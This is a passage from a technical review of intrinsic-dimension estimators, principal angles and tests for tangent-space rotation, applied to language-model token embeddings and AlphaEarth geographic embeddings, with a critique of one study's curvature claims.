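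The bias arises because the denominator averages squared dot products between pairs of points, and the usual formula counts each point paired with itself. These self-pairs make the denominator too large. Chun and colleagues leave them out, along with the corresponding terms in the numerator. They also give a weighted version for local dimension.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

The other two measures rely on how quickly the number of points in a neighbourhood grows with its radius. In a d-dimensional region of constant density, the number of points within distance r grows as r^d. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. So in high dimensions, most neighbours lie near the edge of the neighbourhood, at nearly equal distances from its centre.

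The Levina–Bickel estimator measures how nearly equal they are. If T_j is the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

A common way to combine the estimates from many points is to take their harmonic mean, which averages the brackets and then inverts the result. For example, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and k = 3. The point at 0 has neighbours at distances 1, 3 and 7, so its bracket is (ln 7 + ln(7/3))/2, or 1.40. The other three brackets are 1.45, 0.49 and 0.36. The mean of all four is 0.92, and the estimated dimension is 1.08.

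TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. It takes the ratio μ of the second distance to the first, and combines N points as

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

On a line, half of the ratios should exceed 2, but in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand should. The four points have ratios of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, whose natural logarithms sum to 2.60, so TwoNN estimates the dimension as 4/2.60, or 1.54. The true dimension is 1, and the participation ratio is also 1 because all the variance lies along the line. Some of TwoNN's error here is chance, but the formula also tends to overshoot. For N independent ratios, the estimate averages N/(N − 1) times the true dimension, which is a third too high for four points and negligibly high for thousands.

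Both estimators assume that the points fall at random, with constant density and dimension across the neighbourhood. This is less plausible in larger neighbourhoods, but small ones give noisy estimates. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues, 2025) cites a variance of about d²/(k − 3) for the Levina–Bickel estimate at a single point. If the true dimension d is 10 and k is 20, the standard error is about 2.4.

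Rao and colleagues also show that TwoNN estimates can depend on how the points are sampled. They tested SatCLIP, a model that converts a latitude and longitude into a vector. For one version of the model, TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.0 when they sampled locations at random over the globe, but 44 when they placed the locations on a Fibonacci lattice, an evenly spaced spiral pattern. This is likely because even spacing makes the two nearest neighbours almost equally distant, which produces a high TwoNN estimate even when the dimension is low. The Levina–Bickel estimate with 20 neighbours rose only from 2.0 to 2.4.

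When the true dimension is high, estimates are usually too low. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) simulated data with known dimensions and found that both estimators underestimated the dimension, by drastically more as it rose. Filling a high-dimensional region densely takes an enormous number of points, so even the nearest neighbours in a realistic sample are not very close.

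### Estimates for geographic and language models

Rao and colleagues studied location encoders, models like SatCLIP that take only geographic coordinates as input. The embeddings had 256 to 512 dimensions, but their estimated intrinsic dimension was roughly 2 to 10. SatCLIP's was near 2 on the distance-based estimators. GeoCLIP, which learned from geotagged photographs, was above that range, at 11 to 13.

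The GeoCLIP figure of 11 cannot be a true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a function cannot raise the dimension of its input if it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor, and most neural networks meet that condition. A location has two coordinates, so the vectors can form at most a two-dimensional surface. This surface probably folds so tightly that the sampled points appear to vary in many directions. The estimate also depends on scale. With points sampled over land, the Levina–Bickel estimate for GeoCLIP was 12.8 with 5 neighbours, 10.3 with 50 and 15.1 with 200. Such numbers are best read as the apparent dimension at a given sample spacing and neighbourhood size.

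The same theorem casts doubt on a popular finding about how dimension changes across network layers. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated intrinsic dimension across the layers of 28 language models and found that it typically rises, peaks and then falls. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, and conclude that the estimates do not reflect even its relative size across layers. Their argument is most straightforward for image networks, where each layer's vector depends only on the previous layer's vector. In a language model, the vector for the last word also takes in information from earlier words, so its dimension could grow.

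In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) applied local PCA to token embeddings, the input vectors for words and word fragments. They took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token and counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. In GPT2-medium, which has 1,024 coordinates, the count was 508 for "56", 577 for "police" and 635 for the fragment "oit". A random Gaussian cloud, which has no lower-dimensional structure, needed 611 components on the same test, so the absolute counts are weak evidence for their interpretation that the tokens lie near a lower-dimensional manifold. The differences between tokens are more informative. Tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings, such as other numbers, and the counts were often similar across models of the same family.

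Local dimension varies between tokens in deeper layers too. *Less is More* (2025) applied TwoNN to neighbourhoods of 128 vectors from language models' final layers and found that the dimension estimates varied widely within each model. The study mainly uses the average estimate to track changes during training and warns against comparing absolute values between architectures.

The contents of a neighbourhood can matter as much as its size. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns. With 100 nouns, each noun has a cloud of 100 vectors. An estimate from 16 neighbours then mostly measures how one noun's vector changes with context, while an estimate from 512 neighbours mostly measures how nouns differ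 from one another. The researchers predicted that the switch between these two regimes would begin when the number of neighbours, k, equals the number of passages per noun, and the data matched this at every k they tried, from 16 to 512.

The number of different words sampled can change which part of speech appears to have the higher dimension. When Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. In ordinary text, nouns appeared to have the higher dimension, but that sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions.

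### Why a low local dimension does not prove curvature

Curved and flat data can both have a local dimension well below their global participation ratio, so this gap alone does not show that a space is curved. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2. The three crossing lines of the earlier example are flat, but they also have a local dimension of 1 almost everywhere and a participation ratio of 2. Separate flat clusters that point in different directions would produce a gap too.

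The global dimension can exceed the local dimension even when every cluster has the same orientation. Suppose 11 clusters are short, parallel line segments whose centres are equally far apart. The centres span ten dimensions evenly, so the global participation ratio is about 10. But the local dimension is 1, nothing is curved, and a single direction describes the variation within every cluster. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that image datasets often consist of separate manifolds, one for each class of image, so separate clusters are a realistic possibility.

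In SatCLIP, curvature explains the difference between local and global dimension. Its 256-coordinate vectors have a local dimension of about 2, but Rao and colleagues needed 84 principal components to explain 99% of their variance. The model is a continuous function of position on the globe, so its vectors form one connected surface, and a smooth two-dimensional surface cannot extend into 84 directions without bending. Without knowing how the model works, one would have to compare the orientations of neighbourhoods to tell curvature from clustering, because the two numbers alone are consistent with both.

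### Whether there is a manifold at all

Local PCA returns a tangent space even when the data have none. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four language models lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted the other tokens within distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold, the slope at small radii equals the dimension and should stay constant. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly at a threshold of p = 0.001.

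A second test allows the space to be a fibre bundle, which may have more dimensions at short range than at long range. For example, a narrow strip of paper is two-dimensional up close but looks like a line from a distance. On a fibre bundle, the slope may fall as the radius grows but should not rise, so the test rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis if the slope rises significantly.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | 0.1% of tokens | Fibre-bundle rejections | Median dimension (small / large radius) |
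|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 108 / 5 |

The rejections are rare. If the threshold of 0.001 applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about the number of rejections in the fourth column, which is close to the actual counts. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing, but the counts are persuasive only if that correction covers the whole vocabulary. The smallest p-values are stronger evidence, because in every model at least one is low enough to remain significant after such a correction (about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in GPT2). So a few tokens do seem to have irregular neighbourhoods. Even for these tokens, Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection may mean the surface is sharply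 curved rather than that no manifold exists. A failure to reject does not show that the rest of the space is a manifold.

They also argue that the local dimension varies too much for a single manifold. In GPT2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates ranged from 20 to 531. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces much of this to a group of unusually short vectors near the origin. Two perpendicular vectors of length ρ are about 1.41ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from a vector near the origin. In a high-dimensional space where most vectors are nearly perpendicular, the short vectors are therefore the nearest neighbours of almost all the others, at almost equal distances. Nearest-neighbour estimators give a very high dimension when the distances are this similar.

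Quemy re-ran the test on 4,000 GPT2 tokens. Removing the shortest 10% of vectors reduced the median small-radius dimension from 507 to 41 but hardly changed the large-radius dimension. Formal rejections fell from three to two, so the short vectors do not explain the rejections. Scaling every vector to length 1 also removed the inflation in Quemy's own per-token estimates for GPT2. AlphaEarth's vectors already have length 1, so they cannot have this problem.

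A stratified space is an alternative to a single manifold. It consists of manifold pieces, called strata, which can differ in dimension and can meet one another. A sheet of paper with a thread glued to it and the three crossing lines are both examples. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, argued that the token embeddings of GPT2, Llemma7B and Mistral7B have this structure. In GPT2, the median local dimension was about 16 for tokens containing digits and 498 for the others. Quemy's result suggests that 498 is much too high, though digits may still form a separate, lower-dimensional stratum.

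Local PCA works poorly on stratified data because no single value of d suits every stratum. It also mixes the directions of strata where they meet. At the crossing of the three lines, it returns two directions, although each line has only one. A sparse dictionary can work better if the strata are flat, because it can give each stratum its own entries, as it does for the three lines.

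## Measuring how tangent spaces rotate

Two lines in a plane differ by a single angle. Two ten-dimensional tangent spaces in a 64-dimensional embedding space may share some directions and be perpendicular along others, so it takes ten angles to describe how they differ. Local PCA is noisy, so two estimates of the same tangent space will also differ. We therefore need to know how large an angle noise alone would produce before we can interpret a large angle as rotation.

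### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each subsequent angle is found the same way among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace has no directions left. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) states the standard result that these angles are unique, although the directions that produce them need not be.

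The usual way to compute them, which *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) credits to Björck and Golub, is a singular value decomposition (SVD). Let the columns of A be perpendicular unit axes for one d-dimensional subspace, and let the columns of B be the same for the other. The matrix AᵀB holds the dot products between the two sets of axes, and the SVD factors it as

$$A^{\top}B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_d)\,V^{\top}$$

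where U and V only rotate or reflect. The numbers on the diagonal, the singular values, are the cosines of the principal angles.

As an example, take the floor of a room, with axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a ramp that contains the direction (1, 0, 0) and rises at 60 degrees along (0, 0.5, 0.87). Suppose that local PCA describes the ramp by a different pair of perpendicular axes, (0.71, 0.35, 0.61) and (0.71, −0.35, −0.61). Then

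$$A^{\top}B = \begin{pmatrix}0.71 & 0.71\\ 0.35 & -0.35\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The angle is 0 because the floor and the ramp share a direction, and 60 degrees is the ramp's slope. Comparing only the first axis of each plane would give a dot product of 0.71, or 45 degrees, which matches neither principal angle.

Researchers often condense the list of angles into one number, and the choice matters. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, a study that uses the geometry of language-model activations to predict SAE error, take the average squared sine:

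$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sin^2\theta_i = 1-\frac{1}{d}\lVert A^{\top}B\rVert_F^2$$

The last term adds up the squares of all the entries of AᵀB. The whole expression equals 0 for identical subspaces, 1 for perpendicular ones and 0.375 for the floor and the ramp.

The largest angle is more sensitive to noise than the average squared sine. Suppose two estimates agree perfectly on a ten-dimensional tangent space, but each also includes an eleventh direction of pure noise. The two noise directions lie in the remaining 54 dimensions and are typically about 84 degrees apart. This makes the largest angle about 84 degrees, while the average squared sine is only about 0.09. Rahman and colleagues report one "principal angle" per comparison for AlphaEarth, but their description of the method doesn't specify which one it is or how many dimensions the tangent spaces have.

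### Subspaces, first components and curvature

The angle between two neighbourhoods' tangent spaces can be completely different from the angle between their first principal components (PC1s). On a flat sheet, every tangent space is the same, so all principal angles are zero. But if the data form a long north–south streak in one neighbourhood and a long east–west streak in another, the two PC1s are 90 degrees apart. Conversely, if the data on both the floor and the ramp vary most along their shared direction, the PC1s coincide even though the planes differ by 60 degrees.

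Neither angle is a curvature, because curvature is the angle turned per unit of distance. On a circle of radius R, moving a distance s along the curve turns the tangent by s/R radians. A step of length 1 turns it by 57 degrees if the radius is 1, and by 5.7 degrees if the radius is 10. *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (2024) gives a version for manifolds of any dimension:

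$$\angle(T_p, T_q) \le \frac{\text{distance from } p \text{ to } q \text{ along the manifold}}{\text{local reach}}$$

The local reach is roughly the radius of the tightest bend. An angle of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) between points 0.5 apart implies a bend with a radius of 0.48 or less somewhere on the manifold. The same angle between points 5 apart could come from a bend with a radius of 4.8. Distance along the manifold is hard to measure from a cloud of points, but *Local criteria for triangulation of manifolds* (2018) gives a similar bound, based on straight-line distance, for nearby points.

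AlphaEarth's vectors lie on a sphere, so the reference value for curvature is 1 rather than zero. This is the curvature of the flattest surface they could form, a slice of the sphere through its centre. If two vectors on such a slice are 20 degrees apart, their tangent spaces have one principal angle of 20 degrees and the rest are zero.

### Aligning local axes

Local PCA returns axes for the tangent space, but the sign of each axis is arbitrary, and if several variances are equal, any rotation of the corresponding axes is equally good. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that recombining the axes leaves the approximation to the tangent plane unchanged. Principal angles do not depend on the choice of axes, but anyone who wants to carry a label such as "wetter" from an axis in one neighbourhood to an axis in the next has to match the axes first.

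Singer and Wu (2011), in *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian*, match them by finding the orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) closest to AᵀB. The solution is to compute the SVD and leave out the diagonal matrix:

$$O = UV^{\top}$$

In the ramp example, O has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Applying it to the ramp's axes turns them into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87), the closest possible match to the floor's axes. The 60-degree slope remains because no choice of axes can remove it. The SVD separates the arbitrary choice of axes, which goes into O, from the tilt of the plane, which stays in the diagonal matrix.

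Singer and Wu align only nearby points, for which O approximates parallel transport, which slides an arrow along a surface without turning it within the surface. Their method, vector diffusion maps, connects the data points in a network where each link has its own alignment matrix and a weight that is larger for closer pairs. The network can be used to average arrows from different tangent spaces and to define a new measure of distance between data points. *Local Manifold Explanations with Tangent Space Regression* (He, Wang and Mishne, 2026) uses a related operator to explain local variation in terms of a few interpretable features while keeping the explanations consistent between neighbours.

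Aligning every pair of neighbours does not produce one consistent set of axes for the whole manifold. If an arrow on a globe slides, without turning, from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole, it returns at 90 degrees to its original direction. On a curved surface, which axis gets the label "wetter" can therefore depend on the route.

Local tangent space alignment, the method that Zhang and Zha present in *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment*, has a different goal: one set of coordinates for all the points. Local PCA first gives each point j in neighbourhood i a set of local coordinates θ_j^(i). The method then looks for global coordinates τ_j, along with one matrix L_i per neighbourhood, such that

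$$\tau_j - \bar\tau_i \approx L_i\,\theta_j^{(i)}$$

where τ̄_i is the average of the global coordinates in the neighbourhood. Zhang and Zha minimise the total squared error over all neighbourhoods, which reduces to an eigenvector calculation. Because L_i can rotate, flip or stretch the local axes, their original orientation does not matter. The neighbourhoods overlap, so the global coordinates of a point have to suit several of them at once. In this way, a rolled-up sheet can be flattened into a map even though its tangent planes turn through every angle. The resulting coordinates are functions of position, like the date in the example of the year, and not fixed directions in the embedding space.

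### What chance alone produces

In a high-dimensional space, a low cosine is the expected result when two directions are unrelated. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle θ between two random directions in n dimensions, whose density is proportional to (sin θ)ⁿ⁻². Averaging the absolute cosine over this distribution gives

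$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos\theta| = \frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For n = 64 the answer is 0.10.

Rahman and colleagues use the same approximation as their baseline for PC1 but evaluate it as 0.125, when it equals 0.0997. 0.125 is the root mean square, because the squares of a unit vector's 64 coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/64, and the square root of that is 1/8. A mean absolute cosine should be compared with 0.10, the baseline they use for their linear probes.

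Even 0.10 is the right baseline only if a local PC1 could point anywhere in the 64 dimensions. Suppose instead that the data lie on a flat ten-dimensional sheet that is much longer in one direction than in the others, so the global PC1 runs along its length. The nearest neighbours of a point well inside the sheet fill a small ball. If the density of points is roughly constant, the true variance in that ball is the same in all ten directions, and the direction of the sample's PC1 is random within the sheet. The formula with n = 10 gives an expected alignment with the global PC1 of 0.26.

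A flat sheet with round neighbourhoods would therefore produce a mean alignment of 0.26, so this value is not evidence of curvature. The alignment can fall further without any curvature if the neighbourhoods are long in some direction other than the global PC1, as in the four-point example. Comparing neighbourhoods with each other has the same problem if the comparison uses only PC1. In ten dimensions, about 88% of pairs of random directions are more than 60 degrees apart, and the same would be true of the PC1s of separate round neighbourhoods on the sheet.

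The baseline for whole subspaces depends on their dimension. Aubrun derives the distribution of all the principal angles between two random subspaces in the limit of a large space. If each subspace takes up a fraction α of the dimensions (with α no more than a half), the squared cosines range from 0 to 4α(1 − α). With α = 10/64 the upper limit is 0.53, so the angles run from about 43 to 90 degrees. In a space of only 64 dimensions the smallest angle is usually a little larger, about 48 degrees on average according to an approximation from *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008). The largest angle is usually within a few degrees of 90. Absil, Edelman and Koev derive its exact distribution in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces*.

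The baseline for the average squared sine is simpler to calculate. A random direction in 64 dimensions has, on average, 10/64 of its squared length inside a given ten-dimensional subspace, so the expected average squared sine between two random subspaces of that size is 1 − 10/64, or about 0.84.

| Unrelated pair | Space available | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 64 dimensions | Mean absolute cosine 0.10 |
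| Two directions | 10 dimensions | Mean absolute cosine 0.26 |
| Two 10-dimensional subspaces | 64 dimensions | Mean squared sine 0.84 |
| Two 10-dimensional subspaces | 13 dimensions | Mean squared sine 0.23 |
| Two 32-dimensional subspaces | 64 dimensions | Mean squared sine 0.50 |

In 13 dimensions, two ten-dimensional subspaces must share at least seven directions, so at least seven of their principal angles are zero however the subspaces are oriented. Similarly, if a cloud of embeddings varies mostly within a small part of its space, even unrelated neighbourhoods will look partly aligned, so random subspaces of the full space are too lenient a baseline for claims of agreement.

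When no formula fits, simulation can provide a baseline. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, measures the overlap of subspaces by the average cosine of their principal angles. It compares the results with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, which can show that two subspaces overlap more than they would by chance. To show that tangent spaces rotate, we would instead need to find that they overlap less than noisy estimates of a single subspace do.

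### Near-equal variances

Real neighbourhoods are rarely perfectly round, but a slight elongation does not make PC1 reliable. Suppose the true variance on the ten-dimensional sheet is 1.2 along one direction and 1.0 along the other nine, and that a researcher estimates the covariance matrix C from 100 neighbours. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the estimated PC1 can stray from the true one. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) prove in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the limit is

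$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert\hat C - C\rVert}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

The numerator is twice the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction, and the denominator is the gap between the two largest true variances, here 0.2. For 100 points from a roughly round ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the error is about 2√(10/100) + 10/100 = 0.73, so the bound is 2 × 0.73/0.2 = 7.3. Since a sine is never more than 1, this bound doesn't rule out any angle, and the estimated PC1 could be perpendicular to the true one. Guaranteeing an angle below 30 degrees would require reducing the error to 0.05, which takes about 16,000 neighbours.

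A bound this loose does not prove that the actual error is large, but a more precise result suggests that it is. According to a classical formula that *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) reviews, when the number of dimensions p and the number of points n are both large, the estimated PC1 loses all relation to the true one unless the top variance exceeds the others by a factor of more than

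$$1+\sqrt{p/n}$$

For 10 dimensions and 100 neighbours the threshold is 1.32, and the ratio in the example is only 1.2. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) adds that for fixed numbers of dimensions and points there is no sharp threshold, only a rising probability of losing the direction. The estimated PC1 in the example should therefore be only slightly better than a random direction in the sheet. The typical error would be about 32 degrees with 1,000 neighbours and 16 degrees with 4,000, according to the same formula. The guarantee requires far more neighbours than that, but even these neighbourhoods may be too large to be local.

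The tangent space as a whole can be far more stable than any of its axes. For the subspace spanned by the first d components, the denominator in the bound of Yu and colleagues is the gap between variance d and variance d + 1, so near-ties among the first d variances no longer affect the bound. If the data do not vary off the sheet, 11 points in general position are enough to recover the sheet exactly, while PC1 is still almost random with 100 points. If each of the 54 directions off the sheet has a variance of 0.01, the largest angle between the true sheet and an estimate from 100 points is about 6 degrees, according to a first-order calculation.

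This stability depends on a clear drop in variance after the tenth component. If the variances decline gradually, there is no clear choice of dimension, and the last few directions of the estimated subspace are as unstable as PC1 was in the example. Kaslovsky and Meyer likewise treat a small drop as a sign that the estimated tangent space contains a direction perpendicular to the true tangent space.

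### Designing a sound test

A test for rotation should compare whole tangent spaces that all have the same number of dimensions. Singer and Wu, for example, set this number to the median of the local dimension estimates. Reporting the full list of principal angles, and repeating the analysis with a few more and a few fewer dimensions, would show whether the result depends on one or two unstable directions.

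The measured angles then need a flat control. A researcher can simulate neighbourhoods that all have the same tangent space, give them the same number of points and the same variances as the real ones, and run the same procedure on them. Any angle that appears in the control is estimation error. (For embeddings of unit length, the control should lie on a slice of the sphere.)

Matching the variances takes care because small samples exaggerate the differences between them. With 100 points, a ten-dimensional cloud whose true variance is 1 in every direction can easily produce measured variances from about 0.5 to 1.7. If the researcher used those measured values as the simulation's true variances, the control would have a much clearer PC1 than the real data, and its angles would be too small. The researcher should instead tune the control's true variances until its measured variances match those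 of the real data.

Other measures of curvature also need such a control. Zaher and colleagues also compute the share of local variance outside the tangent space, and subtract the share at 30 neighbours from the share at 200. On a curved surface the difference is positive. But PCA fits 30 points more closely than 200, so noisy flat data tends to give a positive difference too.

One way to measure the noise without simulation is to divide a point's 200 nearest neighbours at random into two halves of 100 and estimate a tangent space from each. Both halves describe the same place, so any angles between the two tangent spaces are noise. If the angles between tangent spaces at different places, also estimated from 100 neighbours each, are no larger, there is no evidence of rotation. The neighbourhoods of the two places should not share points, because shared points produce shared errors and make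 the tangent spaces look more alike. Zaher and colleagues compare each point with its five nearest neighbours, using 50 points for each tangent space, so many of their neighbourhoods probably overlap.

Curvature is the angle of rotation divided by the distance between the two points in embedding space. Distance on the ground can't replace it, because a lake and the field beside it may have very different embeddings. Zaher and colleagues do not divide by distance, so their measure can differ between two layers of a model just because the points in one are more widely spaced. But dividing without first removing the noise can be worse than not dividing at all. If noise alone produces an angle of 10 degrees between points 0.1 apart, the division gives a false curvature of 1.7, equivalent to a radius of 0.57.

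Plotting the average squared sine against distance avoids this. On a smooth manifold, real rotation disappears as the distance shrinks to zero, but noise does not. The height of the curve near zero distance therefore estimates the noise, and the rise above it reflects curvature. The plot can also help distinguish a curved surface from a set of flat clusters, where the angles should stay at the noise level within each cluster and jump between clusters.

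Finally, the analysis should be repeated with different numbers of neighbours, such as 50, 100, 500 and 2,000. Angles that come from noise should shrink as the neighbourhoods grow. A real rate of rotation should stay roughly constant over some range of sizes, until the neighbourhoods are so wide that curvature distorts the estimated tangent spaces. A further check would be to use an estimator that does not rely on local PCA, such as the one in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025), which finds tangent directions from the gradients of smooth functions defined over the whole dataset.

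## Local and global geometry in AlphaEarth embeddings

The main evidence that AlphaEarth's local and global geometry differ comes from the April 2026 study by Rahman and colleagues. Their measurements show that the leading global component describes variation within a neighbourhood poorly. It is much less clear whether the tangent spaces rotate, because a flat space could produce several of the same measurements and the reported tangent angle is ambiguous.

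### The sample

Rahman and colleagues used 12.1 million vectors from the database behind the dimension dictionary, about 1.73 million for each year from 2017 to 2023. According to *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, the vectors come from a grid over the contiguous United States with points about 2.75 km apart. Rahman and colleagues chose 10,000 probe locations, applied local PCA to 100 neighbours of each, and repeated the analysis with 20, 500 and 2,000 neighbours.

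"Global" in this study means the whole sample from the contiguous United States, which covers about 5% of the Earth's land. PCA on data from the whole planet might give a PC1 with a different direction.

Each vector also covers more land than an ordinary AlphaEarth pixel, because Rahman extracted the embeddings at a scale of 1 km instead of 10 m. Earth Engine, Google's platform for satellite data, builds coarse pixels by averaging fine ones, and Google describes the embeddings as suitable for such aggregation. The average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so the vector for a mixed landscape lies inside the unit sphere unless it is rescaled. For a square that is half forest and half field, the average lies roughly midway along the straight line between the forest vector and the field vector. Some of the variation in the sample therefore comes from differences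 in the mix of land types, and its direction depends on which types occur together in a region.

### The measurements

| Measurement | Neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | whole sample | 13.3 |
| Participation ratio, mean | 100 | 10.0 |
| Local intrinsic dimension (Levina–Bickel), mean | 20 | 10.4 |
| Local intrinsic dimension (Levina–Bickel), mean | 100 | 9.3 |
| Alignment of local and global PC1, mean absolute cosine | 20 | 0.150 |
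| Alignment of local and global PC1, mean absolute cosine | 100 | 0.169 |
| Alignment of local and global PC1, mean absolute cosine | 2,000 | 0.210 |
| Share of probes with a tangent angle above 60 degrees | 100 | 84% |

The first global principal component accounts for 17.6% of the variance and is mainly a gradient of moisture and vegetation. The second accounts for another 11.5% and is mainly a temperature gradient.

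Local dimension is lowest in the Great Plains and highest along mountain fronts and at transitions between biomes. The few places where the local PC1 aligns well with the global PC1 are mostly in the Great Plains and parts of the Southeast. Tangent angles are largest in the mountainous West, and places with large tangent angles also tend to have low alignment.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the manifold is "genuinely curved" and that its main directions rotate from place to place. They base this on the dimension estimates, the alignment and the tangent angles.

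### Does the gap in dimension show curvature?

The local intrinsic dimension (10.4) divided by the global participation ratio (13.3) is 0.78. Rahman and colleagues reason that this quotient would be near 1 for a flat manifold, so a lower value indicates curvature.

A flat manifold can give a quotient far from 1. For example, a flat ten-dimensional sheet with a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of the other nine has a participation ratio of 19²/109, or about 3.3, so the quotient is 10/3.3, or about 3. Flat data can give any value from 1 upwards, depending on how unevenly the variance is spread. A value below 1 is evidence against a single flat sheet if both estimates are accurate, but it doesn't show that the data is curved, since the 11 parallel line segments described earlier give about 0.1.

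The gap is also small enough for estimation error to matter. The Levina–Bickel estimator tends to be too low when the true dimension is high, which lowers the quotient. Comparing local and global participation ratios avoids that estimator but introduces the small-sample bias that Chun and colleagues described. Their approximation corrects the local value of 10.0, measured from 100 points, to 1/(0.10 − 0.01), or 11.1. If nearby places are so similar that 100 points give only as much information as 50 independent ones, the corrected value is 12.5, close to the global 13.3.

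The vectors probably don't all lie on one flat ten-dimensional sheet. The estimates don't show whether the data bend, form clusters or consist of connected pieces of different dimension, and they don't measure how quickly the local directions change.

### Does low alignment show rotation?

The mean alignment of 0.169 is about 70% above the corrected random baseline of 0.10, but only about a third above the printed baseline of 0.125. If the 10,000 probes are roughly independent, the standard error is about 0.001, so the local and global components are clearly related, though weakly.

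Rahman and colleagues take 1.0, the top of the scale, as the value for a globally consistent space, but a space reaches 1.0 only if every neighbourhood is stretched in the same direction as the whole sample. Even the flat ten-dimensional sheet with round neighbourhoods gives only 0.26. The measured alignment is lower still, which suggests that neighbourhoods tend to vary along directions other than the global PC1.

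This may be because, as in the four-point example, the global PC1 mostly reflects differences between regions. Moisture and vegetation differ greatly between Arizona and Georgia but may differ little within one neighbourhood in either state.

Rahman and colleagues also point out that alignment rises only slowly with neighbourhood size. How surprising this is depends on whether neighbours are the nearest points in the embedding or on the map. In a ten-dimensional region of the embedding with constant density, going from 20 to 2,000 neighbours widens the neighbourhood by a factor of only 100^(1/10), or about 1.6. On the map, the same change widens it tenfold, from about 11 km to about 110 km. In both cases, 2,000 points are a tiny part of the sample, so alignment need not be close to 1 at this size, though it must reach 1 when the neighbourhood includes every point.

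Some of the rise probably comes from better estimation, since 20 points barely determine a PC1 in ten dimensions. The local PC1 also explains a smaller share of the variance as the neighbourhood grows. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to larger neighbourhoods containing more diverse environments, but sample size alone can produce the same pattern. In a perfectly round ten-dimensional cloud, where the true share is 10%, the measured PC1 holds about 25% of the variance with 20 points, 16% with 100 and 11% with 2,000.

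### What does the tangent angle measure?

Because Rahman and colleagues do not specify which angle they report or how many dimensions they kept, the 84% figure has several possible meanings.

If the angle is measured between two local PC1s, 84% of pairs exceeding 60 degrees would be no evidence of rotation, because about 88% would do so on the flat sheet with round neighbourhoods. If it is the largest principal angle between ten-dimensional tangent spaces, one unstable direction could be enough to push it past 60 degrees. Unstable directions are likely if the variance falls off gradually, as it does at least at the scale of a whole state. In the Maine data of *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, about 15 components hold 90% of the variance, 22 hold 95% and 43 hold 99%, with no obvious cutoff.

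The reported angle is unlikely to be the smallest principal angle if the tangent spaces have ten dimensions. The smallest angle between unrelated subspaces of that size is about 48 degrees, so most of the compared tangent spaces would have to differ more than unrelated ones do. An average over all ten angles would be the strongest evidence that the local geometry varies. An angle of 60 degrees corresponds to a squared sine of 0.75, and the average squared sine for unrelated subspaces is 0.84, so most pairs would have little in common. Even then, a control with flat geometry would be needed to rule out noise as the cause.

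### Neighbours on the map or in the embedding

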